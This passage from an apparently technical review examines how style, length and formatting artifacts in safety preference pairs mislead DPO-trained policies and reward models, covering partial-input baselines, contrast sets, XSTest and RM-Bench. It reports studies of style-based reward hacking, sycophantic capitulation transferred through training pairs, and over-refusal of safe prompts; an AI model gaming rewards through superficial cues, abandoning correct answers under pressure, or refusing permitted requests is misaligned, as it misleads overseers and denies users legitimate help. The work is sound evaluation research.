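Differences in length and format can also give away the label, and the direction of the difference depends on the models. Curci and colleagues studied pairs in which the larger of two related models always wrote the chosen response. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, and in 87% of pairs from Gemma 2 27B and 9B. It was longer in 48% of pairs from OLMo 2 7B and 1B, so length indicated almost nothing about which response was chosen.

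Formatting revealed the label for a pair of OLMo 2 models. On answers to school mathematics problems, a classifier that used 11 features such as bold text and hash signs, but not length, had an 83% chance of ranking a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one. For another pair of models, it separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly.

In safety data, the shorter response may be the chosen one. When Wang and colleagues paired human-chosen answers from PKU-SafeRLHF with answers from the models they were training, the models' answers were much longer on average. These longer answers also contained stray speaker labels and list symbols unrelated to harm.

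### Seven kinds of pairs and their effect on safety

Wang and colleagues tested how these differences affect a trained policy. They first fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on general and safety examples. They then trained each model with DPO on response pairs made in seven ways for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

To measure safety, they gave the policies 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of test prompts. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the attack success rate is the share of answers that received a 5. "Own" in the table refers to the model in training:

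| Pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer over own answer | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o's answer over own answer | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Larger model's answer over own answer | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Answers from six similar models, ranked by a reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
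| Answers from eleven models, ranked by a reward model | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Own answers, ranked by a reward model | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

For Llama 2, the attack success rate was 0.53 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.10 with the model's own. Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models, although with 100 prompts a gap such as 0.27 versus 0.30 could be chance. The same pattern appeared with prompts from HH-RLHF. The recipe made little difference on general benchmarks, which were mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

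They also report a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful when the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. By this measure, the two Llama 2 policies have similar attack success rates, 0.64 when trained on GPT-4o's answers and 0.66 when trained on the model's own. The policy trained on its own answers evidently avoided the worst harm without using stock refusal phrases very often. Training on the eleven-model pool produced more stock refusals, with an attack success rate of 0.42, but also more answers with the top harm rating.

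The training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses, but stayed higher and fell slowly with self-generated pairs. After the early drop, the loss was nearly flat, so the policy could learn little more from the GPT-4o pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret the quick drop, together with the poor safety results, as reward hacking based on style.

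The researchers also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to separate chosen from rejected responses. On the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen responses and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more on the self-generated pairs. The researchers then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for the different models and recipes, and concluded that safety is best when the pairs are moderately separable. They think pairs that are too easy to separate teach superficial patterns, while pairs that are too hard to separate carry a weak or inconsistent safety signal.

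The plot only weakly supports an optimum. The researchers varied separability only by changing the recipe, which also changed the source of the responses and the labeling method. Easy separation also doesn't prove that the cue is superficial, because a classifier could separate refusals from instructions for a crime by their content. Testing for an optimum would require making pairs from the same source easier or harder to separate without changing the harm in them.

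### Rival explanations

Wang and colleagues looked for the superficial feature but did not find it. They used the pairs with human-chosen answers, which had given Llama 2 an attack success rate of 0.51. The rate was 0.49 after matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 0.60 after removing stray formatting, and 0.53 after keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 rated both responses equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 0.07, so none of these changes is clearly more than noise.

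These failures do not rule out a shortcut. The researchers removed one cue at a time, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the writer would remain recognisable after each change. But Wang and colleagues' fallback explanation, "more complex, latent factors", would be hard to disprove even if it were wrong, and other explanations fit the table at least as well.

One possible explanation is that the labels were poor. In the first three rows of the table, the source of a response decided its label, and nobody compared the two responses for harm. In the other four, a person or a reward model compared them. For all six models, every recipe in the first group led to a higher attack success rate than any recipe in the second. The policies already had some safety training, so some of their rejected answers were probably refusals. DPO would then have trained them away from their own safe behaviour,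 making them less safe even if they learned no shortcut.

Poor labels cannot be the full explanation, because a reward model ranked the answers in both the six-model pool and the self-generated set, yet Llama 2 scored 0.39 with the pool and 0.10 with the self-generated set. Wang and colleagues also suggest that models learn safety best from text close to their own. This explanation applies less directly to a separate reward model, which does not write responses, but a leaked label would mislead it just as easily.

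The human-labelled pairs suggest that distance is not the main cause. The policy wrote neither response in those pairs, yet Llama 2 reached a rate of 0.22. When the researchers kept the human-chosen answers and replaced the rejected ones with the policy's own, the rate rose to 0.51. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had already fine-tuned the policies on answers from the same dataset. A cleaner test would use pairs with both responses written by one outside model, but none of the seven recipes for these prompts did so.

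*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also reports that training a model on its own outputs is not always effective, and concludes that a mismatch between the data and the policy is not the sole or even the primary factor. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO, one of them using pairs the model had generated itself. The report warns that, with a small dataset and a model strongly inclined to comply, training can look perfect and leave behaviour unchanged.

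Self-generated pairs also need a competent labeller. Yang and colleagues had LLaMA 7B write both responses under the same instruction and rank them. The resulting reward model agreed with people on harmlessness in only 35.6% of pairs. With LLaMA 30B, agreement was 45.7%, still worse than guessing.

The clearest evidence that it matters which models write the responses comes from outside safety. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They trained OLMo 3 7B with DPO on pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger Qwen model gives in far more often than the smaller one. OLMo gave in 12% of the time before training and 35% after, but only 0.6% when they swapped the labels.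 Both runs used the same texts, so the texts' distance from OLMo's own writing cannot explain why the effect reversed.

Few responses in the pairs agreed with the user (5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses), and removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help. When the same two models write every pair, they can evidently pass on a difference that no reader would notice in a single pair. Blank and colleagues measured only one kind of sycophancy, in policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether harmfulness spreads in the same way.

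Studies of general training data disagree about how much it hurts performance to draw every pair from the same two models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed treating the larger model's response as chosen, and reported results comparable to those with GPT-4o's labels. The Allen Institute for AI combined such pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1 to train its own model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the two kinds brought complementary gains. But Curci and colleagues found that policies trained on pairs from two fixed models did worse on average than those trained on judged responses from many models. For OLMo 2 1B, the judged data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1. Yet accuracy on the training pairs was much higher with the fixed pairs, as one would expect if the policy had learned to recognise which model wrote each response.

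They then drew responses from nine models without a judge. This improved the average score for three of the four policies, but it remained well below the score with judged data. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues also found a benefit from large pools, which produced safer policies than any fixed pairing of another source with the policy.

In Curci and colleagues' analysis, a large pool of models makes a feature uninformative only if the feature is unrelated to what the judge is looking for. Bold text may meet that condition, but refusal wording does not, which matters for safety. Models that refuse more often also tend to give fewer harmful answers, so a judge of harm will keep choosing their responses however many models are in the pool.

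## Partial-input baselines: what can be told with part of the input hidden

If a dataset contains cues to its labels, a model can predict them without information that the task is supposed to require. Researchers test for this with a partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested with part of every input hidden. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch, and tests it on the reduced test set. If the hidden part is necessary for the task, the new model should do no better than guessing.

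### Inference without the premise

Two groups made the method well known in 2018 by applying it to natural language inference. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and two-word sequences, on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from several genres, it reached 53.9% on genres in its training data and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

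In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. Its accuracy on SNLI was 69.0%. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and exactly as well on the other four. It scored 86.6% on a dataset that other researchers had generated automatically from annotations of the roles words play in a sentence, where the best published result was 80.6%.

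These results showed a serious problem because an inference label describes a relation between two sentences. "A man is asleep" contradicts a caption about a man running and follows from a caption about a man taking a nap. A model that never receives the caption cannot work out the relation, yet it was right about two-thirds of the time. Poliak and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the world could justify some of these predictions, since a few hypotheses are true or false whatever the premise. But many of the words that predicted the label, such as "nobody", reflected only the crowdworkers' habits.

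Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into examples that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise and those it had not. They tested three leading models trained on both sentences. The best was right on 93.4% of the first group and 72.7% of the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. However, the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

### Why response pairs are different

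A response-only baseline that ranks 90% of pairs correctly may have learned artifacts or may have learned to recognise harmful text, because harm is often visible in the response alone. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of artifacts here than it was in natural language inference.

The prompt also has a different role, because both responses in a pair share it. Suppose a reward model's score is a sum of one term for the prompt and one for the response:

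r(x, y) = f(x) + g(y).

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between the two scores, and there the prompt term cancels:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = g(y⁺) − g(y⁻).

A prompt-only baseline doesn't see the responses, so it gives both the same score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer when measuring pairwise accuracy. By this definition, a prompt-only baseline scores exactly 50% on any set of pairs, so we learn nothing from running one. It could be informative for a guard model, which labels single texts, because harmful answers may mostly follow harmful requests and the prompt alone could then help predict the label.

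A response-only baseline could reach 100% accuracy if a single ordering of responses agreed with every label. The prompt can improve the ranking only through an interaction, where the same response is better after one prompt and worse after another. The accuracy gap between a full-input model and a response-only baseline indicates how much the labels depend on such interactions. The gap may understate this dependence, because many responses reveal their prompts. For example, "I can't help you insult a colleague" contains nearly the whole request.

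Some developers construct their data so that the better response depends on the prompt. For harmful prompts, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on a language model, pairs a safe answer with an unsafe one. For harmless prompts, it pairs an ordinary answer with a needless refusal and treats the refusal as rejected. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common and every safe answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal, always preferring the refusal gets 50% of pairs right. A response-only baseline could still do better by recognising needless refusals from what they decline to help with, such as baking bread, or from traces of the templates the developers used to produce them.

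### Baselines that isolate artifacts

A more informative baseline hides the words that could express harm and keeps features that should not decide the label. Five versions suit response pairs:

| Baseline | What the model receives | What high accuracy shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | The number of tokens in each response | Length predicts the label | Whether the safer responses are short because they refuse |
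| Function words and punctuation | Words such as "I", "but" and "the", with commas and exclamation marks | Style or source predicts the label | Whether words such as "not" and "never" helped by changing what the response advises |
| First k tokens | The opening of each response, for example 5 or 20 tokens | Openings predict the label | Whether the opening is an artifact or an early sign of real harmlessness |
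| Content words masked | The response with blanks for nouns, verbs and adjectives | Sentence patterns, layout or length predict the label | Which of these the model used |
| New generator | Whole responses from one generator in training and from another in testing | The learned cues carry over to the new generator | Whether they are signs of harm or artifacts that both generators share |

Masking turns the refusal in the colleague example into "I'm ___, but I can't ___ you ___ a ___." The other response becomes "Sure! ___ this one: 'I ___ your ___ twice, and I'd ___ both ___ back.'" The insult is hidden, but anyone who knows how chatbots refuse can still tell which response was chosen. If a model trained on masked text ranks most pairs correctly, a reward model trained on the same pairs could also rank most of them correctly without learning what an insult is.

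The informative figure for the last baseline in the table is the drop in accuracy from one generator to another. Suppose a response-only model gets 95% on new pairs from the generator that wrote its training data and 75% on pairs from another (invented figures). Cues specific to the first generator could account for up to 20 points. Part of the drop might instead come from the second generator writing subtler harm, so a developer should repeat the test with the generators swapped. A small drop does not show that the data is free of artifacts, since Proebsting and Poliak found that different models share many of them.

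The training and test pairs should share no prompts, and the test set has to be large enough to distinguish accuracy slightly above 50% from chance. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% could easily be chance.

Length is the easiest feature to test. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, calculated how often the longer response was the chosen one in three sets of pairs about helpfulness, and trained a reward model on each:

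| Pairs | Longer response chosen | Reward model's pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to open questions, ranked by people) | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack Exchange (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD (generated pairs, labelled by instruction) | 63.1% | 80% |

Length revealed the most about which response was preferred in the generated pairs. In all three cases, the length rule alone achieved between 44% and 50% of the reward model's improvement in accuracy over chance. For safety data, shorter responses may be preferred instead. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. They suggest that a short response, such as a refusal to answer, is often harmless. A length baseline for safety data should therefore learn from the training pairs whether shorter or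 longer responses tend to be preferred.

No one appears to have published the pairwise accuracy of a response-only baseline on safety data. Wang and colleagues' linear classifier was a similar test, but it could use the harmfulness of the responses as well as their style.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, came closer to isolating one feature of safety pairs. They measured how much a feature reduces a model's uncertainty about the label:

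usable information = H(label) − H(label given the feature),

where H is the model's average loss in bits on held-out examples. For two equally likely labels, the maximum is 1 bit. The researchers used T5, a small language model, and treated anything above 0.01 bits as useful. For a model that is equally and correctly confident about every pair, 0.01 bits corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%.

On SHP, a Stanford dataset of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the difference in length gave 0.066 bits of information about which comment ranked higher, while the full text gave 0.117. By the same conversion, these correspond to accuracies of about 65% and 70%. On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, length gave 0.037 bits.

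For the harmlessness pairs, Zhang and colleagues kept only the words in the two responses that appeared on a list of 1,383 profanities. These words helped predict the label but did not contain all the information in the text. They consider this the right outcome, because the dataset would be missing a kind of harmful speech if profanity were useless for prediction, and would reflect a simplistic view of harm if profanity were sufficient. But the test covers only vocabulary linked to harm, so it cannot measure how well refusal wording, length or layout would predict the label.

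### Reward models trained on the first part of a response

The baseline that uses only the opening has a close relative in Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, who trained reward models on truncated responses. They kept the prompt and the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of each response's tokens. The underlying model was Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs with a section on safety. Pairwise accuracy on the safety section was as follows:

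| Training pairs | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| SHP | 79.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 75.9% |

Cutting responses to 40% or 50% of their tokens lowered safety accuracy by at most three points and sometimes raised it. Overall accuracy on RewardBench fell by at most two points. Accuracy changed more in some other sections. With the Skywork pairs, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4% at 40%, while with the RLHFlow pairs, accuracy on reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7% at 50%. These large changes suggest that the results vary a good deal between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

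Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal separating good responses from bad ones is concentrated in the early tokens. They warn that training on this signal may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from human values. The signal could be an artifact, such as a stock opening, but it may also be good evidence, because a response that begins by declining usually goes on to decline, and a poor answer is often poor from its first sentence.

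The SHP result gives some support to the view that openings are good evidence. People wrote the SHP comments, so the habits of language models cannot be the only reason openings are informative. The result does not settle the question for safety, because Reddit users voted for comments they liked and were not judging harm. If the preferred responses in RewardBench's safety pairs can be identified from the openings alone, a reward model that has learned only openings would also do well on those pairs.

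The cuts were also fairly mild. Forty percent of a 200-token response is 80 tokens, which is enough to state most of an answer. Cutting both responses by the same percentage preserves their relative length, so any length cue would remain. Openings contain much of the signal but not all of it. When Qi and colleagues cut further in a separate experiment on UltraFeedback, average accuracy on four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness, fell from 88% with full responses to 79.5% with the first 20% and 70.5% with the first 10%.

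The important cases for a safety reward model are responses whose opening conflicts with the rest, such as one that refuses to write an insult and then writes it. A model trained on only the first 40% of each response cannot learn from harm that comes later. If it scores as well as a model trained on full responses, the test set probably contains few such cases.

### Whether the full model uses the leak

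A strong partial-input baseline reveals an artifact in the data. The baseline had nothing else to learn from, but a model trained on the whole input may not rely on the artifact. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares this to training a person on examples that permit cheating. A person who isn't given the necessary context has to cheat, but someone who is given all the context may still learn to do the task properly.

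They tested this by training RoBERTa, a language model, on SNLI. It reached 70% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then chose examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. On 300 such examples, the RoBERTa model trained on both sentences gave the new label at least 76% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A word-based model with access to both sentences was right on only 16% of the examples. RoBERTa had evidently learned to use the premise in most cases, despite the artifacts in its training data.

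In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one part of the input with the corresponding part of another example chosen at random, and counted how often the model's prediction changed. Across ten datasets and four tasks, they found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the data. As they gave GPT-3 more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but its predictions changed less often after a replacement, so a model can become more accurate on ordinary test data while using the replaced part less.

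Deleting the prompt from a trained reward model's input is easier but harder to interpret. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. When one of these models was used to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% without the reward model. Its scores changed more when the researchers attached the wrong question or altered the numbers in the right one, so it was not simply ignoring the question. Elazar and colleagues explain that deletion is misleading because a model never received incomplete inputs in training, so its behaviour on them may come from their unfamiliarity.

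For safety reward models, a better test keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt. A developer cannot simply compare a response's score under one prompt with its score under another, because training on pairs leaves f(x) undetermined. The test needs two prompts and two responses, chosen so that the safer response to one prompt is the more harmful response to the other:

| Prompt | "Yes, of course." | "No, of course not." |
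|---|---|---|
| Is it all right to mock a colleague's accent? | More harmful | Safer |
| Is it wrong to mock a colleague's accent? | Safer | More harmful |

When the correct ranking of two answers reverses between two prompts, a reward model of the form f(x) + g(y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer, gets exactly one of the two rankings right, because it ranks the answers in the same order under both prompts. Its pairwise accuracy on such cases is therefore 50%, however well it ranks ordinary pairs. Accuracy reliably above 50% shows that the model uses the prompt to rank the answers.

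Replacing the prompt at random, as in Elazar and colleagues' test, would not work here because a refusal stays harmless after almost any prompt. Someone has to write prompts that reverse the label. A model that passes the test could still rely on other shortcuts. Neither answer in the example contains a refusal cue, so a model could rank both pairs correctly and still overrate apologies elsewhere.

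To find out whether a model uses a specific cue, researchers have to change that cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for model judges that look for errors in records of AI agents' work. The researchers move one cue within a record and leave the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue.

### What a weak baseline can miss

Low accuracy from a partial-input baseline does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI to demonstrate this. In the first, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only baseline can only guess, because it receives each hypothesis with all three labels, but a model that also receives the premise can read the label from it.

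A premise-only baseline would detect that artifact, so in the second version they split the label between the two sentences. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
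| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither sentence reveals the label by itself. But a model that sees both sentences can learn the label for each of the nine combinations and get every example right without inference.

They found a milder form of the same problem in the original SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT baseline was 70.1% accurate. When they added only the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the examples that the baseline had got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". Children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling, and the model correctly predicted a contradiction.

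Response pairs can contain artifacts of this kind. In data like Nvidia's, a reward model could learn to prefer a refusal when the prompt contains an alarming word and an answer otherwise. This rule could rank most pairs correctly, but it would wrongly favor refusing a harmless question about the history of a poisoning case. A response-only baseline cannot use the rule because it does not receive the prompt. To look for such rules, a developer can copy Feng and colleagues' second experiment. This involves giving the baseline one simple feature of the prompt, such as its topic or whether it contains a word from a list, and measuring how much accuracy rises.

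A reward model may still learn a shortcut after its training data is filtered until the artifact's baseline drops to chance. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer responses won and lost equally often, with similar differences in length, and then trained new reward models. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 on WebGPT and 0.55 on Stack Exchange to slightly below zero on both. On the generated RLCD pairs, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length alone no longer predicted the label, possibly because the reward model had learned other features of the chosen responses that tend to make a text longer, such as extra detail.

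## Contrast sets: changing the harm or the style, but not both

Unlike partial-input baselines, which test the data, contrast sets test the finished model. A contrast set consists of test examples made by small edits that change only one property.

### Edits that change the correct answer

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers who knew a dataset well, usually its creators, edited test examples by hand to change the correct label. In one dataset, a model must decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. One true sentence describes two chow dogs face to face. Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats", or "two" with "three", makes it false. Nearly all the wording stays the same, so any artifact in the original remains, and a model that relies on it will repeat its old answer.

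The researchers did this for ten datasets and tested a leading model on each. Scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. They also measured contrast consistency, the share of groups in which a model gets the original and every edited version right, which ranged from 8.0% to 78.8%. Four of the ten datasets show the spread:

| Dataset and task | Original test set | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
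| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| DROP: questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Consistency is stricter than accuracy. Suppose each group contains an original and one edited version with the opposite label. A model that ignores the edit gives both the same answer, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero.

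To check whether edited examples are simply harder, the researchers answered samples from four datasets themselves, using edits that other people had written. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. Their largest drop was on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, where the model's score fell by 15.1 points. Difficulty may explain part of the model's drop there, but not all of it.

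Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits based on where a model fails, because the test then reflects that model's quirks. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out, since nobody can write every possible edit.

### Training on edited texts

Edited examples can also serve as training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. An older kind of neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both versions, it scored about 82% and 92%. When trained only on original reviews, BERT had a much smaller drop, from 87.4%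 to 82.2%.

Simpler models trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. The workers left such words in place when they reversed the verdict, so in the combined data each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted the label. The edits had the same effect in natural language inference, where a hypothesis-only baseline trained and tested on edited sentence pairs scored 34.2%, no better than always giving the most common label.

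However, editing also leaves traces. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These traces did not reveal a review's sentiment, because the workers had edited in both directions. But in critique and revision, the revised response is always the chosen one, so a reward model could learn to recognise revised text. A developer can prevent this by also editing harmless responses into harmful ones.

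Very small edits may also be too uniform to teach a model much. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews, and in some settings the results were better training data than the hand-made edits. Small edits are still better for testing, where the aim is to know exactly what changed.

### Crossing harm with manner

Ordinary safety pairs usually compare a harmless refusal with a harmful compliant answer, so harm and manner change together. To separate them, a developer can write four responses to the same prompt, combining harmless or harmful content with a refusing or compliant manner. For the request for insulting messages to a colleague, the four could be:

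| | Refusing manner | Compliant manner |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | **A.** "I'm sorry, but I can't write insults. You could send: 'Your report took me a while to read. Could you put the conclusions first next time?'" | **B.** "Sure, I'm happy to help with this. You could send: 'Your report took me a while to read. Could you put the conclusions first next time?'" |
| Harmful content | **C.** "I'm sorry, but I can't write insults. You could send: 'Your report took me a while to read. Could you have someone competent write it next time?'" | **D.** "Sure, I'm happy to help with this. You could send: 'Your report took me a while to read. Could you have someone competent write it next time?'" |

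The two openings have seven words each, and the two messages differ only in their second sentence. Comparing A with C, or B with D, tests harm, because the manner is the same in both responses. Comparing A with B, or C with D, tests manner, because the message is the same. All four answer one prompt, so their scores are comparable. Averaging over the two comparisons of each kind gives

harm effect = ½ [(r_A − r_C) + (r_B − r_D)]

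manner effect = ½ [(r_A − r_B) + (r_C − r_D)].

Adding and subtracting these shows why ordinary pairs are uninformative:

r_A − r_D = harm effect + manner effect

r_B − r_C = harm effect − manner effect.

A and D resemble an ordinary training pair, and a model can rank them correctly from a large manner effect alone. It ranks B and C correctly only if the harm effect is larger than the manner effect. The manner effect need not be zero, since a developer may have reasons to prefer one manner slightly, but it should never be large enough to rank an insult above a polite message.

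Here are invented scores for five prompts, each with four responses built in the same way:

| Prompt | A: harmless, refusing | B: harmless, compliant | C: harmful, refusing | D: harmful, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |

For prompt 1, the harm effect is 1.2 and the manner effect is 1.7, so the harmful response with an apology scores 0.5 higher than the harmless one without it. This reward model ranks the responses correctly for all five prompts on the ordinary comparison, A against D, but for only two on B against C.

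The flip rate is the share of examples whose ranking changes after an edit that should not change it. In the comparison between B and D, both responses are compliant. Adding a refusing opening to the harmful response turns D into C. This changes the ranking for prompts 1 and 3, so the flip rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Prompt 5 does not count because the model ranked the harmful response higher both before and after the edit. A model that is always wrong has a flip rate of zero, so the flip rate means little without the model's accuracy.

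Group consistency applies Gardner and colleagues' measure to these groups. A group counts as correct only if both harmless responses score above both harmful ones, which requires four correct comparisons. In the example, 15 of the 20 comparisons are correct (75%), but only the groups for prompts 2 and 4 pass, so consistency is 40%. Random scores would pass one group in six. A model that scored responses by manner alone, and guessed when the manner was the same, would get half the comparisons right but pass no groups, because it would always put C above B.

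This design excludes a plain refusal with no message because it also differs from the other responses in length and usefulness, so comparing it with them would not isolate the effect of harm or style. Models do write mixed responses like A, as one benchmark's tests showed, though such responses may look contrived.

### XSTest and RM-Bench

That benchmark is XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which was built to find models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, violence in video games and historical events. It also has 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) became one about killing a person. For some types, two safe prompts share one unsafe contrast.

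The best-known results are from 2023 and are now out of date. Llama 2's largest chat model, with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. It partially refused another 21.6%, for example by declining to discuss killing and then suggesting ways to pass time at an airport. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%.

XSTest edits prompts and evaluates a policy's replies, so on its own it doesn't test a reward model. A developer can adapt it by pairing each prompt with a refusal and a compliant answer, so that the correct ranking of the two responses reverses between a safe prompt and its unsafe contrast.

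RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, uses XSTest prompts in roughly this way. Liu and colleagues collected a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt and had GPT-4o produce three versions of each: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "normal" if the two versions share a style, "easy" if the correct one is more elaborate, and "hard" if the incorrect one is. Across all subjects, the model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones.

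The safety part has 157 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 284 harmful ones that it should refuse. Results for five of the nearly 40 models show how differently a reward model can do on the two groups. The last three come from the Allen Institute's Tülu series, trained with DPO on different preference data:

| Model | Should answer, normal | Should refuse, normal | Should refuse, easy | Should refuse, hard |
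|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 38.2% | 99.1% | 76.9% | 99.7% |
| Tülu 13B, HH-RLHF data | 58.6% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 98.0% |
| Tülu 13B, Nectar data | 90.5% | 84.5% | 97.1% | 39.4% |
| Tülu 13B, Chatbot Arena data | 94.3% | 29.8% | 63.7% | 10.1% |

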